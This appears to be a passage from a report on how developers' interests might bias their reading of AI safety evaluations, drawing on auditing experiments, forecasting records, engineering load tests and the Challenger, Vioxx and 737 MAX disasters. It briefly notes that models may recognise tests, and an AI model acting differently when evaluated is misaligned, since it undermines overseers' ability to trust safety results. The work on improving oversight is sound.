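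*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment on how an auditor's client affects their judgment. The researchers recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, but nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told that the company in question had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outsider thinking of investing in it. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the potential investor.

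That gap is modest, and the evidence for it isn't overwhelming (p = 0.037). The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. However, the auditors had good reason to guard against bias. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal, and the consent form they signed was titled "Auditor independence and bias". Nobody was actually paying them to please a client, and they never had to defend their answers to one, so real clients may influence auditors more.

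We can't tell from this experiment which auditors were wrong, because the cases had no right answers. The investor's auditors might have been too strict. A second experiment by Moore and colleagues came closer to measuring error. Ordinary volunteers advised either the buyer or the seller of a company that a panel of accounting and finance professors had valued at $14 million. The volunteers then privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus if they came within $3 million of the professors' figure.

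| | Advisers to the buyer | Advisers to the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Average private estimate | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| How far they thought their role had moved it | Down $0.13 million | Up $0.89 million |

The advisers could earn a bonus for accurate private estimates and had nobody to impress, yet the two groups' estimates still differed by almost $8 million. They knew their role had influenced them but greatly underestimated how much. Deliberate slanting does not easily explain this, because people who had knowingly exaggerated in public could have corrected for it in private and earned the bonus.

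Advisers' financial incentives made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some advisers got a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped their client would reward them with more business. In a third experiment everyone got a flat fee, and the two sides still disagreed by about $5 million. With only 56 advisers in each experiment, a moderate effect of pay could easily have gone unnoticed. But the results suggest that removing a safety evaluator's bonus for an on-time release might not remove the bias.

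Taking a side moved people's estimates in that side's favour, with buyers' advisers guessing too low and sellers' advisers too high. By the same reasoning, an outside group looking for dangerous behaviour in AI models could lean towards alarm. If the judgments that decide releases lean towards reassurance, it would be because the developers who make them have an interest in release.

### Would trained evaluators do the same?

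These experiments are good at showing the cause and direction of the bias. Participants were randomly assigned an unwelcome result or a side to work for, so differences between the groups can't be explained by differences in the people. The experiments are much less informative about how large a bias to expect in an expert team with written rules, several reviewers and weeks to think.

Developers should make fewer errors if they expect to have to justify their judgments or know that a lot depends on them. In experiments that Kunda reviewed, people who were told this about their judgments generally thought more carefully and made fewer common errors. The warning had to come before they saw the evidence, not just before they made the judgment. Time pressure made the errors worse. However, the people in these experiments had no reason to prefer one answer, so we can't assume that the same warnings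 would work on someone who wants to release a model.

Kunda also argued that people can't believe whatever they like, because they need a justification that "would persuade a dispassionate observer". This should limit the bias more when a result is clear than when it is open to several readings. There are many respectable reasons to doubt an AI evaluation score, including leaked answers, broken tools and models that recognise the test. The auditors worked under written rules too, but Moore and colleagues deliberately chose cases that those rules didn't settle. Many judgments about whether a model has crossed a threshold are also not settled by written rules.

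Having several reviewers helps only if they can influence the decision. Arthur Andersen had an internal group whose job was to hold its auditors to high standards, but the firm's leaders overruled it on Enron. Moore and colleagues (2006) recommended making professionals answer to people whose respect they need and whose views they can't easily guess. An AI company doesn't meet the second condition if the final reader of its risk reports is a chief executive who everyone knows wants to launch next week.

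Nobody appears to have run an experiment of this kind on AI evaluators. Medical trials come closer to their work, by comparing assessors who know which treatment a patient received with assessors who don't. Researchers could run one on AI evaluators without much difficulty by giving experienced evaluators the same set of test transcripts, and telling half of them that the score was above the danger threshold and half that it was below. The researchers would plant flaws in the transcripts, half making the model look too dangerous and half making it look too safe. They could then count which flaws each group found, how long people spent looking and how often they asked for another run. They could also ask the evaluators beforehand what score they expected, which would help separate doubt about a surprising result from doubt about an unwelcome one.

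## What forecasting records show about the direction of error

Experiments can show that people treat unwelcome results differently from welcome ones, but many can't show who was right. Forecasting records make it possible to check, because forecasts can later be compared with the actual sales, costs or test scores. Some records also show what happened when staff overruled a computer's forecast, which is close to what an AI developer does when it reinterprets a failing safety test.

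### How to score a record

The method is to pair each judgment with its outcome and average the signed errors. An error again counts as positive when people were too hopeful, whether about sales, costs or the danger of a model.

Suppose software predicts that a firm will sell 100 boxes of soap next month. The sales team raises the forecast to 130, and the firm sells 110. The team moved the forecast in the right direction but too far, so it went from 10 boxes too low to 20 too high. If the firm had sold only 90 boxes, the team would have moved the forecast in the wrong direction, from 10 boxes too high to 40 too high.

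Comparing a forecast's error before and after people adjust it shows how the adjustment affected accuracy. Doing this separately for upward and downward adjustments shows whether people handle good and bad news equally well.

People who adjust forecasts on unreliable hunches tend to overshoot. Even an unbiased team's forecasts will therefore tend to be too high after it raises them on a hunch and too low after it lowers them on one. An upward bias would show up as larger errors after upward changes than after downward ones.

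Similarly, if a company's safety reviewers cleared some models that later turned out to be dangerous, that alone wouldn't show that they lean towards optimism, since unbiased reviewers make such mistakes too. We would want to compare those cases with ones where the reviewers overruled a passing result, but a company that rechecks only its bad results has no such cases.

### Overruling the sales software

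Sales forecasting offers the closest measured parallel to overruling a safety test. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Raising a forecast was much less likely to improve its accuracy than lowering it, and was more often a change in the wrong direction. The researchers took this as a sign of "a general bias towards optimism".

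An earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), gives detailed figures for four companies. Three made drugs, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast for every product. Staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production then met to discuss promotions, customers and recent sales, and agreed on a final figure. They told the researchers they were aiming for accuracy.

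These are the results for the three manufacturers, with errors as a percentage of actual sales.

| | Staff raised the forecast | Staff lowered the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 4,013 | 3,392 |
| Changes in the wrong direction | 34.4% | 28.3% |
| Median signed error of the software | −9.8% | +14.0% |
| Median signed error after the change | +9.4% | −2.2% |
| Final forecast was too high | 66.4% | 45.8% |

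The staff had information that the software lacked, and they usually changed its forecasts in the right direction, whether up or down. Their downward changes removed nearly all of the error, but their upward changes replaced an underestimate with an equally large overestimate. The upward changes were also bigger, with a median of 20% against 14%, but not by enough to explain the difference in results.

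Mistakes also tended to persist. After a change in the wrong direction, 43.3% of upward changes in the next period were wrong too, compared with 34.4% of upward changes overall. So the staff weren't just expecting the right event a month too early.

Percentage errors can mislead because a forecast can exceed sales by 300% but can't fall short of them by more than 100%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013) warned in *Measuring forecasting accuracy* that many error measures are unsuited to scoring human changes to sales forecasts. After upward changes, the average absolute error rose from 29.1% to 39.6%, but the median fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. A minority of very bad upward changes probably caused most of the rise in the average. Counting changes in the wrong direction avoids this problem because it ignores their size, and by that count the gap between upward and downward changes is real but modest.

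At the retailer, 50.6% of upward changes went in the wrong direction, compared with 20.5% of downward ones. In a later article for practitioners, *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin explained that the retailer's staff had often been estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and so had deliberately aimed high. The staff called these figures forecasts, and scoring them as forecasts made the staff look very optimistic.

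AI developers' decisions could easily cause the same confusion in the opposite direction. If an analyst scored Anthropic's cautious decision about biological safeguards as an estimate of the risk, the company would look alarmist. To measure bias, we need to know what the staff thought was most likely, separately from what they decided to do.

Taken together, the changes made by staff at the three manufacturers reduced the average absolute error by 3.6 percentage points. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that it would have fallen by more than 20 points if the companies had banned upward changes and kept the downward ones. They found that rule by looking back at the data, so it would probably do less well on new forecasts, and they didn't recommend it. Upward changes can be justified, because companies run promotions that the software doesn't account for.

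The main result has held up in more data. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human changes typically improved forecasts for just over half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward changes typically helped, particularly large ones. The researchers found only weak evidence that staff made good use of information the software lacked. A statistical correction for the staff's bias improved the forecasts.

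Hoping that a computer is wrong may not be the only reason people overrule it badly. Sales staff presumably hope for high sales, but they also raise forecasts for different reasons than they lower them. The effect of a promotion may be harder to predict than the loss of a customer, and people overshoot more when their information is worse, so some of the gap could come from the difficulty of the task. Either way, managers would have been right to demand better reasons for the hopeful changes. A developer that wants to overrule a failing safety test is also making a hopeful change.

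### Cost overruns

Cost estimates for public construction projects err much further on the low side, and researchers have argued for decades about why. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Actual costs averaged 28% above the estimates, and 86% of the projects cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

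Flyvbjerg and colleagues used the estimate available when officials decided to build. Promoters objected that early estimates are bound to be rough and that projects change. Los Angeles, for example, added safer crossings and better pavements to a light-rail line, so the finished line wasn't the one in the estimate. The researchers replied that people had relied on the early estimate when they made the decision, and that rough estimates should be too high about as often as too low. By the same logic, a record of an AI developer's judgments should use the judgment it relied on at release, not a later revision.

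There are three main explanations for the overruns:

- **Bias.** Planners sincerely expect too little to go wrong.
- **Strategy.** Promoters know that a low estimate will help them win approval, so they give one.
- **Selection.** Officials tend to approve the projects that look cheap, including those that look cheap only by mistake.

In 2002, Flyvbjerg and colleagues argued that strategic misrepresentation, which they called lying, best explained the errors. They reasoned that planners should have improved with experience if the errors were honest. They acknowledged that they hadn't proved the errors were deliberate, and that proving it would take interviews or surveys about what forecasters and promoters had intended.

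Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021), in *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, later examined 2,062 public projects from 104 countries. Average cost overruns ranged from 24% for roads to 85% for dams, and estimates hadn't improved in 86 years. This time they attributed the errors mainly to psychology. But the lack of improvement doesn't show whether planners are biased or dishonest, because people can make the same sincere mistake for generations.

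Flyvbjerg and Bester also conceded that selection could produce overruns even if every estimate were honest. For example, five proposed bridges might each cost $100 million to build, while engineers estimate the costs at $80, $90, $100, $110 and $120 million, which is right on average. If the government builds the two with the lowest estimates, they overrun by 25% and 11%. The record of finished bridges then shows only overruns, because the bridges with accurate or high estimates were never built.

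It's hard to tell how much of the real overrun comes from selection. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggested that road estimates may be better because American states often receive road money by formula, so there is less need to make a project look cheap. That fits the strategy explanation, but it fits selection too, since officials who don't choose between projects can't favour the ones with mistakenly low estimates. On the other hand, selection should also leave projects with fewer benefits than planners expected, and benefits fell only 6% short on average. That is a problem for the idea of general optimism as well. (Rail was an exception, with 34% fewer passengers than forecast.)

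Selection could also make AI developers err toward optimism. Suppose a company trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety scores. Part of that version's advantage is probably luck, so it will tend to be more dangerous than its scores suggest, even if everyone interprets them fairly. False alarms about the versions the company holds back may also go undiscovered, just as nobody finds out that an unbuilt bridge would have cost less than its estimate.

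### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent AI forecasts mostly underestimated what models would be able to do. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. The people who expected too much were mostly company leaders, and they weren't far off.

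Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

An earlier tournament on existential risk gave a similar result. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed the 38 questions resolved so far. Forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on three well-known tests, and superforecasters were again particularly far off.

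These errors are much less independent than they look. Todd explains his own misses by saying that progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the two trends. Anyone who did the same would have guessed too low on mathematics, coding and revenue because of a single mistake about the trend. A hundred forecasts like these are therefore much weaker evidence of a lasting bias than a hundred sales forecasts for unrelated products.

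General AI progress is also not the same as an increase in danger. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is more helpful here because it covers some dangerous abilities. It scored forecasts from 421 people, mostly early in their careers, who expected rapid progress and worried about its risks. Four of the tests used a percentage score.

| Test | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Signed error (points) |
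|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | +20.0 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 |
| Average | | | +6.6 |

Without the hacking test, the average error would be only +2.1. The largest miss was on the most obviously dangerous ability, but we can't infer a pattern from one test. Some forecasters had assumed that developers would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny. The developers reported them anyway, which is weak evidence against the suspicion that companies hide bad results.

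The same people gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating for hacking risk from low to medium, a 65% chance that it would do the same for autonomy, and a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for biological and similar weapons from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. This is only limited evidence that the forecasts were too low. Even if the probabilities were right, all three ratings would rise about 12% of the time if the risks were independent, and more often if they tended to rise together. OpenAI also assigned the ratings itself, so if it was too lenient or too strict, that error would distort the forecasters' scores.

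The clearest underestimate of a dangerous ability concerns virology. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters estimated when AI would match the best of several teams of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most predicted that this would happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The experts considered this ability important, and the median expert thought it would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%.

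### When people expected too much

Another biology forecast was wrong in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit, put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks and gave about half of them access to AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The rest had only the internet. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete three core tasks involved in building a virus.

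| Predicted by | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for novices using AI was about 22 percentage points too high, so it overstated the risk. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the furthest off.

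The trial was too small to show that AI made no difference. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), only 4 of the 77 novices with AI and 5 of the 76 without it completed the tasks. The results were compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The forecasters' median predictions imply that AI would slightly more than double the rate, which the trial can't rule out. AI also seems to have helped with one of the tasks, growing human cells. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the novices with AI managed it, compared with 63% of the others. The forecasters were clearly wrong, though, to expect far more novices to succeed.

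Experts underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test and overestimated what novices would achieve with it in a laboratory. Thresholds for biological weapons usually concern what novices can do with AI's help, but developers mostly measure how AI performs on written tests. This trial would have given some support to a developer who argued in mid-2025 that high test scores exaggerated the danger from novices. That argument weakens as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since then.

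METR's study of software developers also found that people expected too much of AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, 39% among economists and 38% among machine-learning experts.

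The programmers barely changed their minds after doing the work, and still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They misjudged AI's effect on their speed even though they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer (the correlation between predicted and actual times was about 0.6).

Thresholds for automated AI research depend on how much AI speeds researchers up. If a developer measured this by asking its staff, their enthusiasm for the tools could make the model seem more dangerous than it was. People who like AI may therefore overestimate how useful a model is but underestimate how much harm it could do. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would be a mistake to assume that a company's optimism always makes its models look safe.

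The 2025 result is also out of date. METR (2026) ran a second experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers seemed to take 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones 4% less, although neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most were missing. Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to measure what they could do without it, and the measurements tend to understate its effect.

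Some AI forecasters have also overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario, described extremely rapid progress towards superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. They had expected much faster progress than most people, so it isn't surprising that they overestimated it rather than underestimating it.

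### Judgments that nobody can score

In the AI records, people mostly underestimated test scores, including scores for dangerous abilities, but in at least two careful trials they overestimated how much AI helped the people using it. The records therefore don't show that everyone underestimates danger. The errors do show that dangerous abilities can arrive sooner than expected, but most of these forecasters had no model to release, so their errors are weak evidence of whether a developer's interests distort its judgment. The sales records are more relevant to that question, because the people overruling the software worked for the company and could see the software's figure.

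But unlike sales staff, who find out within weeks whether they were right, AI developers often never find out. The severe harms that thresholds describe are so rare that waiting for them wouldn't settle much. For example, the experts' two estimates of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic were 0.3% and 1.5%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic is 97% under the lower estimate and 86% under the higher, so ten years without one would hardly help us decide between them, even though one estimate is five times the other.

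Developers can score smaller claims much sooner. If staff say a model failed a hacking test only because it found leaked answers, they can predict its score on new problems and then test it on them. If they say a low score reflects low ability, they can predict the model's score with a stronger setup. With enough of these predictions, developers could split the overrides in a log into hopeful and unhopeful ones, as Fildes and colleagues did with changes to forecasts.

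However, companies may not keep such records unless someone requires them to. In the survey Fildes and Goodwin describe, 69% of companies said they recorded their reasons for changing a sales forecast. But none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively, even though those companies learned the outcome of every forecast.

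## Records from engineering and drug testing

AI developers rarely learn how dangerous a released model was, but engineers can load a foundation until it fails and compare the result with their prediction. They have done this often enough to measure which way their methods err, and they set their safety margins accordingly. People have also used up a safety margin or explained away a failed test before a disaster, and some of these cases are well documented.

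### Measured and predicted strength

Piles are long steel or concrete columns driven into the ground to hold up bridges and buildings. An engineer predicts how much load a pile can carry from the properties of the soil or from how the pile responds to the hammer that drives it in. A load test then measures how much it can actually carry. The prediction was optimistic if the measured load divided by the predicted load is below 1, and cautious if the ratio is above 1.

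*Interpretation, Appraisal, and Applications*, a chapter of a study for American highway engineers, gives these ratios for many prediction methods. The table shows some of them, including ratios for drilled shafts, which builders make by pouring concrete into a hole.

| Prediction method | Number of cases | Average measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Beta method, steel pipe piles in clay | 12 | 0.45 |
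| Lambda method, concrete piles in clay | 18 | 0.76 |
| Tomlinson's alpha method, steel H-shaped piles in clay | 17 | 0.82 |
| Modified Gates formula (hammer blows) | 384 | 0.94 |
| Nordlund method, concrete piles in sand | 36 | 1.02 |
| Highway agency method, drilled shafts in sand and clay | 44 | 1.19 |
| Signal matching (sensors on the pile) | 377 | 1.37 |
| Original Gates formula (hammer blows) | 384 | 1.79 |

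The methods err in both directions. For driven piles, 29 of the 39 combinations of soil, pile and soil-based method averaged below 1. For drilled shafts, 25 of 30 averaged above 1. Many combinations share the same piles or shafts, so these results aren't independent. The original Gates formula is very cautious, while the Federal Highway Administration's modified version is slightly optimistic.

The researchers' data cleaning made some methods look less cautious than they were. For the soil-based methods, they dropped cases more than two standard deviations from the average. Where the standard deviation is more than half the average, the lower cut-off falls below zero, so they could drop only piles much stronger than predicted.

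### How a margin absorbs a known bias

Engineers allow for errors with a safety factor, which is the predicted strength divided by the load they permit. Suppose a method predicts that a pile will hold 350 tonnes. With the traditional factor of 3.5, the engineer puts no more than 100 tonnes on it. If the method's average ratio is 0.82, such piles really hold about 287 tonnes on average, so the real margin is 2.87:

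real margin = safety factor × average ratio

| Method | Safety factor | Average ratio | Real margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha methods, clay | 3.5 | 0.82 | 2.87 |
| Lambda method, clay | 3.5 | 0.72 | 2.52 |
| Signal matching, some time after driving | 2.25 | 1.16 | 2.61 |
| Signal matching, at the end of driving | 2.25 | 1.63 | 3.66 |

Here, a safety factor of 3.5 gives about the same protection as a factor of 2.25, or less. We can't tell how cautious a safety factor is without knowing the bias of the prediction it is applied to.

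The margin also has to cover the spread around the average. For Tomlinson's method on H-shaped piles, the standard deviation is 40% of the average. If the ratios follow the skewed curve that generally fitted the researchers' data, a safety factor of 2 would leave about 14% of piles weaker than their load, and a factor of 3.5 would leave about 0.5%.

American rules at the time let designers reduce the safety factor from 3.5 to 2 if they planned to load-test piles during construction. For piles in clay, that left a real margin of about 1.5. The researchers called the practice "unreasonable and unsafe" because designers reduced the margin before anyone had run the test.

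When planning how many piles to test, they also allowed a 10% chance of rejecting a good set of piles but only about a 0.1% chance of accepting a poor one. Builders had to include every tested pile in the average, and a good result from a replacement pile couldn't cancel a bad one.

An AI developer could calculate a similar ratio whenever stronger elicitation changes a model's score, and use it to decide how far below a threshold a model has to score.

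### Challenger and the safety factor of three

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep the gas in, and the design assumed the gas would never damage them. But it had eroded O-rings on several earlier flights.

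The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* recounts that gas on a flight a year earlier had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it to a depth of one full radius, so officials described the joint as having "a safety factor of three".

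Feynman objected that this misused the term. A bridge with a safety factor of three can carry three times its expected load without damage, and the extra strength allows for unexpected loads and flaws in the material. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed and the bridge had no safety factor. Similarly, erosion was a sign that something was wrong with the joint, so the depth of the erosion couldn't show that the joint was safe.

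Nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight either, because the amount varied between flights and joints for reasons nobody understood. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements used to fit it were twice the predicted value. Gas had also blown past rings that were barely eroded, so a seal could fail in other ways. Unlike the pile engineers, who had hundreds of tests showing how far their predictions missed, NASA had only a fitted curve and a string of flights that had survived.

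After seeing erosion, NASA in effect moved its threshold from no erosion to erosion of less than one radius. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident, found that management never recommended redesigning the joint or grounding the shuttle until the problem was solved.

### Cracks in the engines

Feynman also examined the shuttle's main engines, which had worked perfectly on Challenger's last flight, to see whether the boosters were a special case. NASA originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run for twice as long without failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft, had the same rule and counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure.

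NASA then found cracks in the blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. A safety factor of two would have limited the blades to about 690 seconds, but NASA set the limit at 1,375. Defenders of the limit pointed out that one set of blades had run for 3,800 seconds without cracking, and half of that, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two other sets that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks after only 1,150 seconds.

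Finally, NASA decided that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Feynman conceded that the engines might be safe, because three had run for a long time with cracked blades without any blade breaking. But he doubted that anyone knew cracks would always grow slowly enough.

He found, however, that the testers of the shuttle's flight software had kept their standards high. So NASA had lowered its standards for more than the part that failed, but not for everything.

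### Rules or pressure?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that engineers at NASA and at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had largely followed their own rules. When they found erosion, they recorded it, analysed it and formally reviewed it. Each time, they judged the risk acceptable, and the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and argued that people can accept growing danger in this way without breaking a rule or hiding anything.

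Other accounts emphasize pressure from managers more, particularly on the night before the launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching if the seals were colder than 53°F (12°C), the seals' temperature on the flight a year earlier. After NASA managers challenged the advice, a senior Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Thiokol withdrew its objection. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had overruled its engineers to accommodate a major customer.

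These explanations partly cover different periods. Vaughan's is better at explaining why engineers accepted erosion for years, when no single launch depended on it. Pressure seems to explain the last night better, although Vaughan argued that even then NASA was applying its usual standards of evidence, and the engineers' data on temperature were weak.

Feynman's figures suggest that not everyone saw the same risk. Working engineers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers estimated it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman asked after the accident, so hindsight may have influenced the engineers, but a NASA document from 1985 had already defended very low estimates. Shuttles eventually flew 135 missions and two were lost, or about 1 in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been less than one in a million.

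If pressure is the main problem, protecting an AI company's evaluators from managers should help a lot. But if Vaughan is right, well-protected evaluators could still accept slightly worse results with each new model because the previous one had caused no harm.

### VIGOR and the protective painkiller

In 2000, Merck's VIGOR trial compared its new painkiller Vioxx with an older one, naproxen, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Vioxx halved the rate of serious stomach problems, the outcome the trial was designed to test. But people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks. The data Bombardier and colleagues (2000) published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* implied 17 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen.

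They suggested that naproxen had protected people's hearts. The trial had no placebo group, so its results couldn't show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. The suggestion had some basis, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. Merck's earlier trials also showed no clear excess of heart attacks with Vioxx compared with a placebo, though they weren't designed to detect one.

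However, naproxen would have had to prevent about three quarters of heart attacks to explain the whole difference, since the two groups were almost the same size. Aspirin, which doctors prescribe to prevent heart attacks, prevents fewer than half. Researchers also knew by then that drugs like Vioxx suppress a substance that helps to prevent clots, which gave a plausible reason to suspect Vioxx itself.

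The article left out heart attacks in three more people on Vioxx, who bring the count to 20, against 4 in the comparison group. The journal's editors objected in 2005 that at least two of the authors had known about these cases well before publication. The authors replied that the heart attacks happened after a cut-off date fixed in advance. But that date was a month earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems, so the trial kept counting the drug's benefits after it stopped counting heart attacks.

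The decisive evidence came from a trial testing whether Vioxx could prevent growths in the bowel. Bresalier and colleagues (2005) compared it with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting problems affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, even though the dose was half that used in VIGOR. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, when it learned of these results.

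Jüni and colleagues (2004) argued in *The Lancet* that the danger was clear from the combined trials by the end of 2000, although VIGOR supplied much of that evidence. They estimated from other studies that naproxen reduces heart attacks by about 14%. Merck's explanation was therefore probably partly true, but a 14% reduction is far too small to account for the result. AI developers can make the same mistake if they find a real flaw in a test and don't check how much of the score it explains.

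### Boeing's slow pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In 2012, more than four years before the plane was certified, Boeing tested in a simulator what would happen if the stabiliser moved when it shouldn't. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that one pilot, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and found the outcome "catastrophic", regulators' term for failures likely to kill several people and destroy the plane.

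A Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether trained pilots would react quickly enough to justify the lower rating of "hazardous", or whether Boeing should assume some wouldn't. Boeing chose "hazardous". Between 2015 and 2018, six versions of an internal document recorded both that rating and the catastrophic result. Boeing found no record of sharing any of them with the FAA, and the project's chief engineer said he first learned of the slow reaction while preparing for an interview with the committee in 2020.

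The test included only two pilots, and one reacted slowly. That result is compatible with a true share of slow pilots anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Boeing had good reason to test more pilots, but instead it relied on FAA guidance that assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. An international review later found no studies supporting the guidance.

Boeing then made the assumption harder to defend. In 2016 it raised the most that MCAS could move the stabiliser at one time, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but didn't redo its analysis of possible failures. It also got the FAA's permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. Boeing expected pilots to treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already trained for. But a faulty sensor could set off MCAS along with a confusing set of alarms, and American accident investigators found that Boeing had never tested that combination.

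Two 737 MAX planes crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a bad sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly. After the first crash, the FAA assumed that only 1 pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly, and still predicted more than 15 further crashes over the life of the fleet if the software wasn't fixed. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

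The investigators examined three flights on which MCAS had misfired, two of which crashed. A misfire that the crew handled easily might have attracted less attention, so the true failure rate was probably below two in three. But a rate of 1 in 100 is hard to reconcile with those flights. CBS News reported that Boeing has since acknowledged its assumptions about pilots' response times were wrong.

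Boeing had a commercial reason to want the lower rating, because it had designed the plane so that airlines wouldn't have to pay for simulator training. But the committee's report, which its Democratic staff wrote, doesn't show that the people who chose the rating thought it was false. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* concluded more narrowly that problems described as lessons of the crashes had been visible long before the crashes happened.

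### The explanations that turned out right

Challenger, Vioxx and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong. Investigators start with a disaster and look for a warning that someone dismissed, and in a large project they will nearly always find one. Suppose engineers explain away 1,000 unexpected results and are right about 995 of them. Inquiries will describe only the other five, so readers may conclude that engineers' explanations are usually wrong.

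We therefore can't use these cases to estimate how often people wrongly explain away a failing result. We also can't use them to judge whether that mistake is more common than the opposite one, because false alarms rarely become known. Feynman's review of the engines and the software is better evidence in this respect, because he didn't choose them for having failed. But he examined only two systems, at an agency that had just lost a shuttle.

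The pile tests don't have this problem, because nobody chose the piles in response to a bridge collapse. They are also the best evidence here against a general tendency towards optimism, because many of the methods err towards caution. However, the ratios measure the bias of formulas, not of people with a stake in the result. Measuring bias in how people reinterpret failing tests would still require a log of scored overrides.

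The disasters are more useful for showing how a mistaken reinterpretation goes uncorrected. Merck could have run a placebo-controlled trial of Vioxx with heart attacks as the main outcome, and Boeing could have tested twenty more pilots in the simulator. Their explanations were plausible enough that neither company did so before the harm occurred.

### When a laboratory may void a failing result

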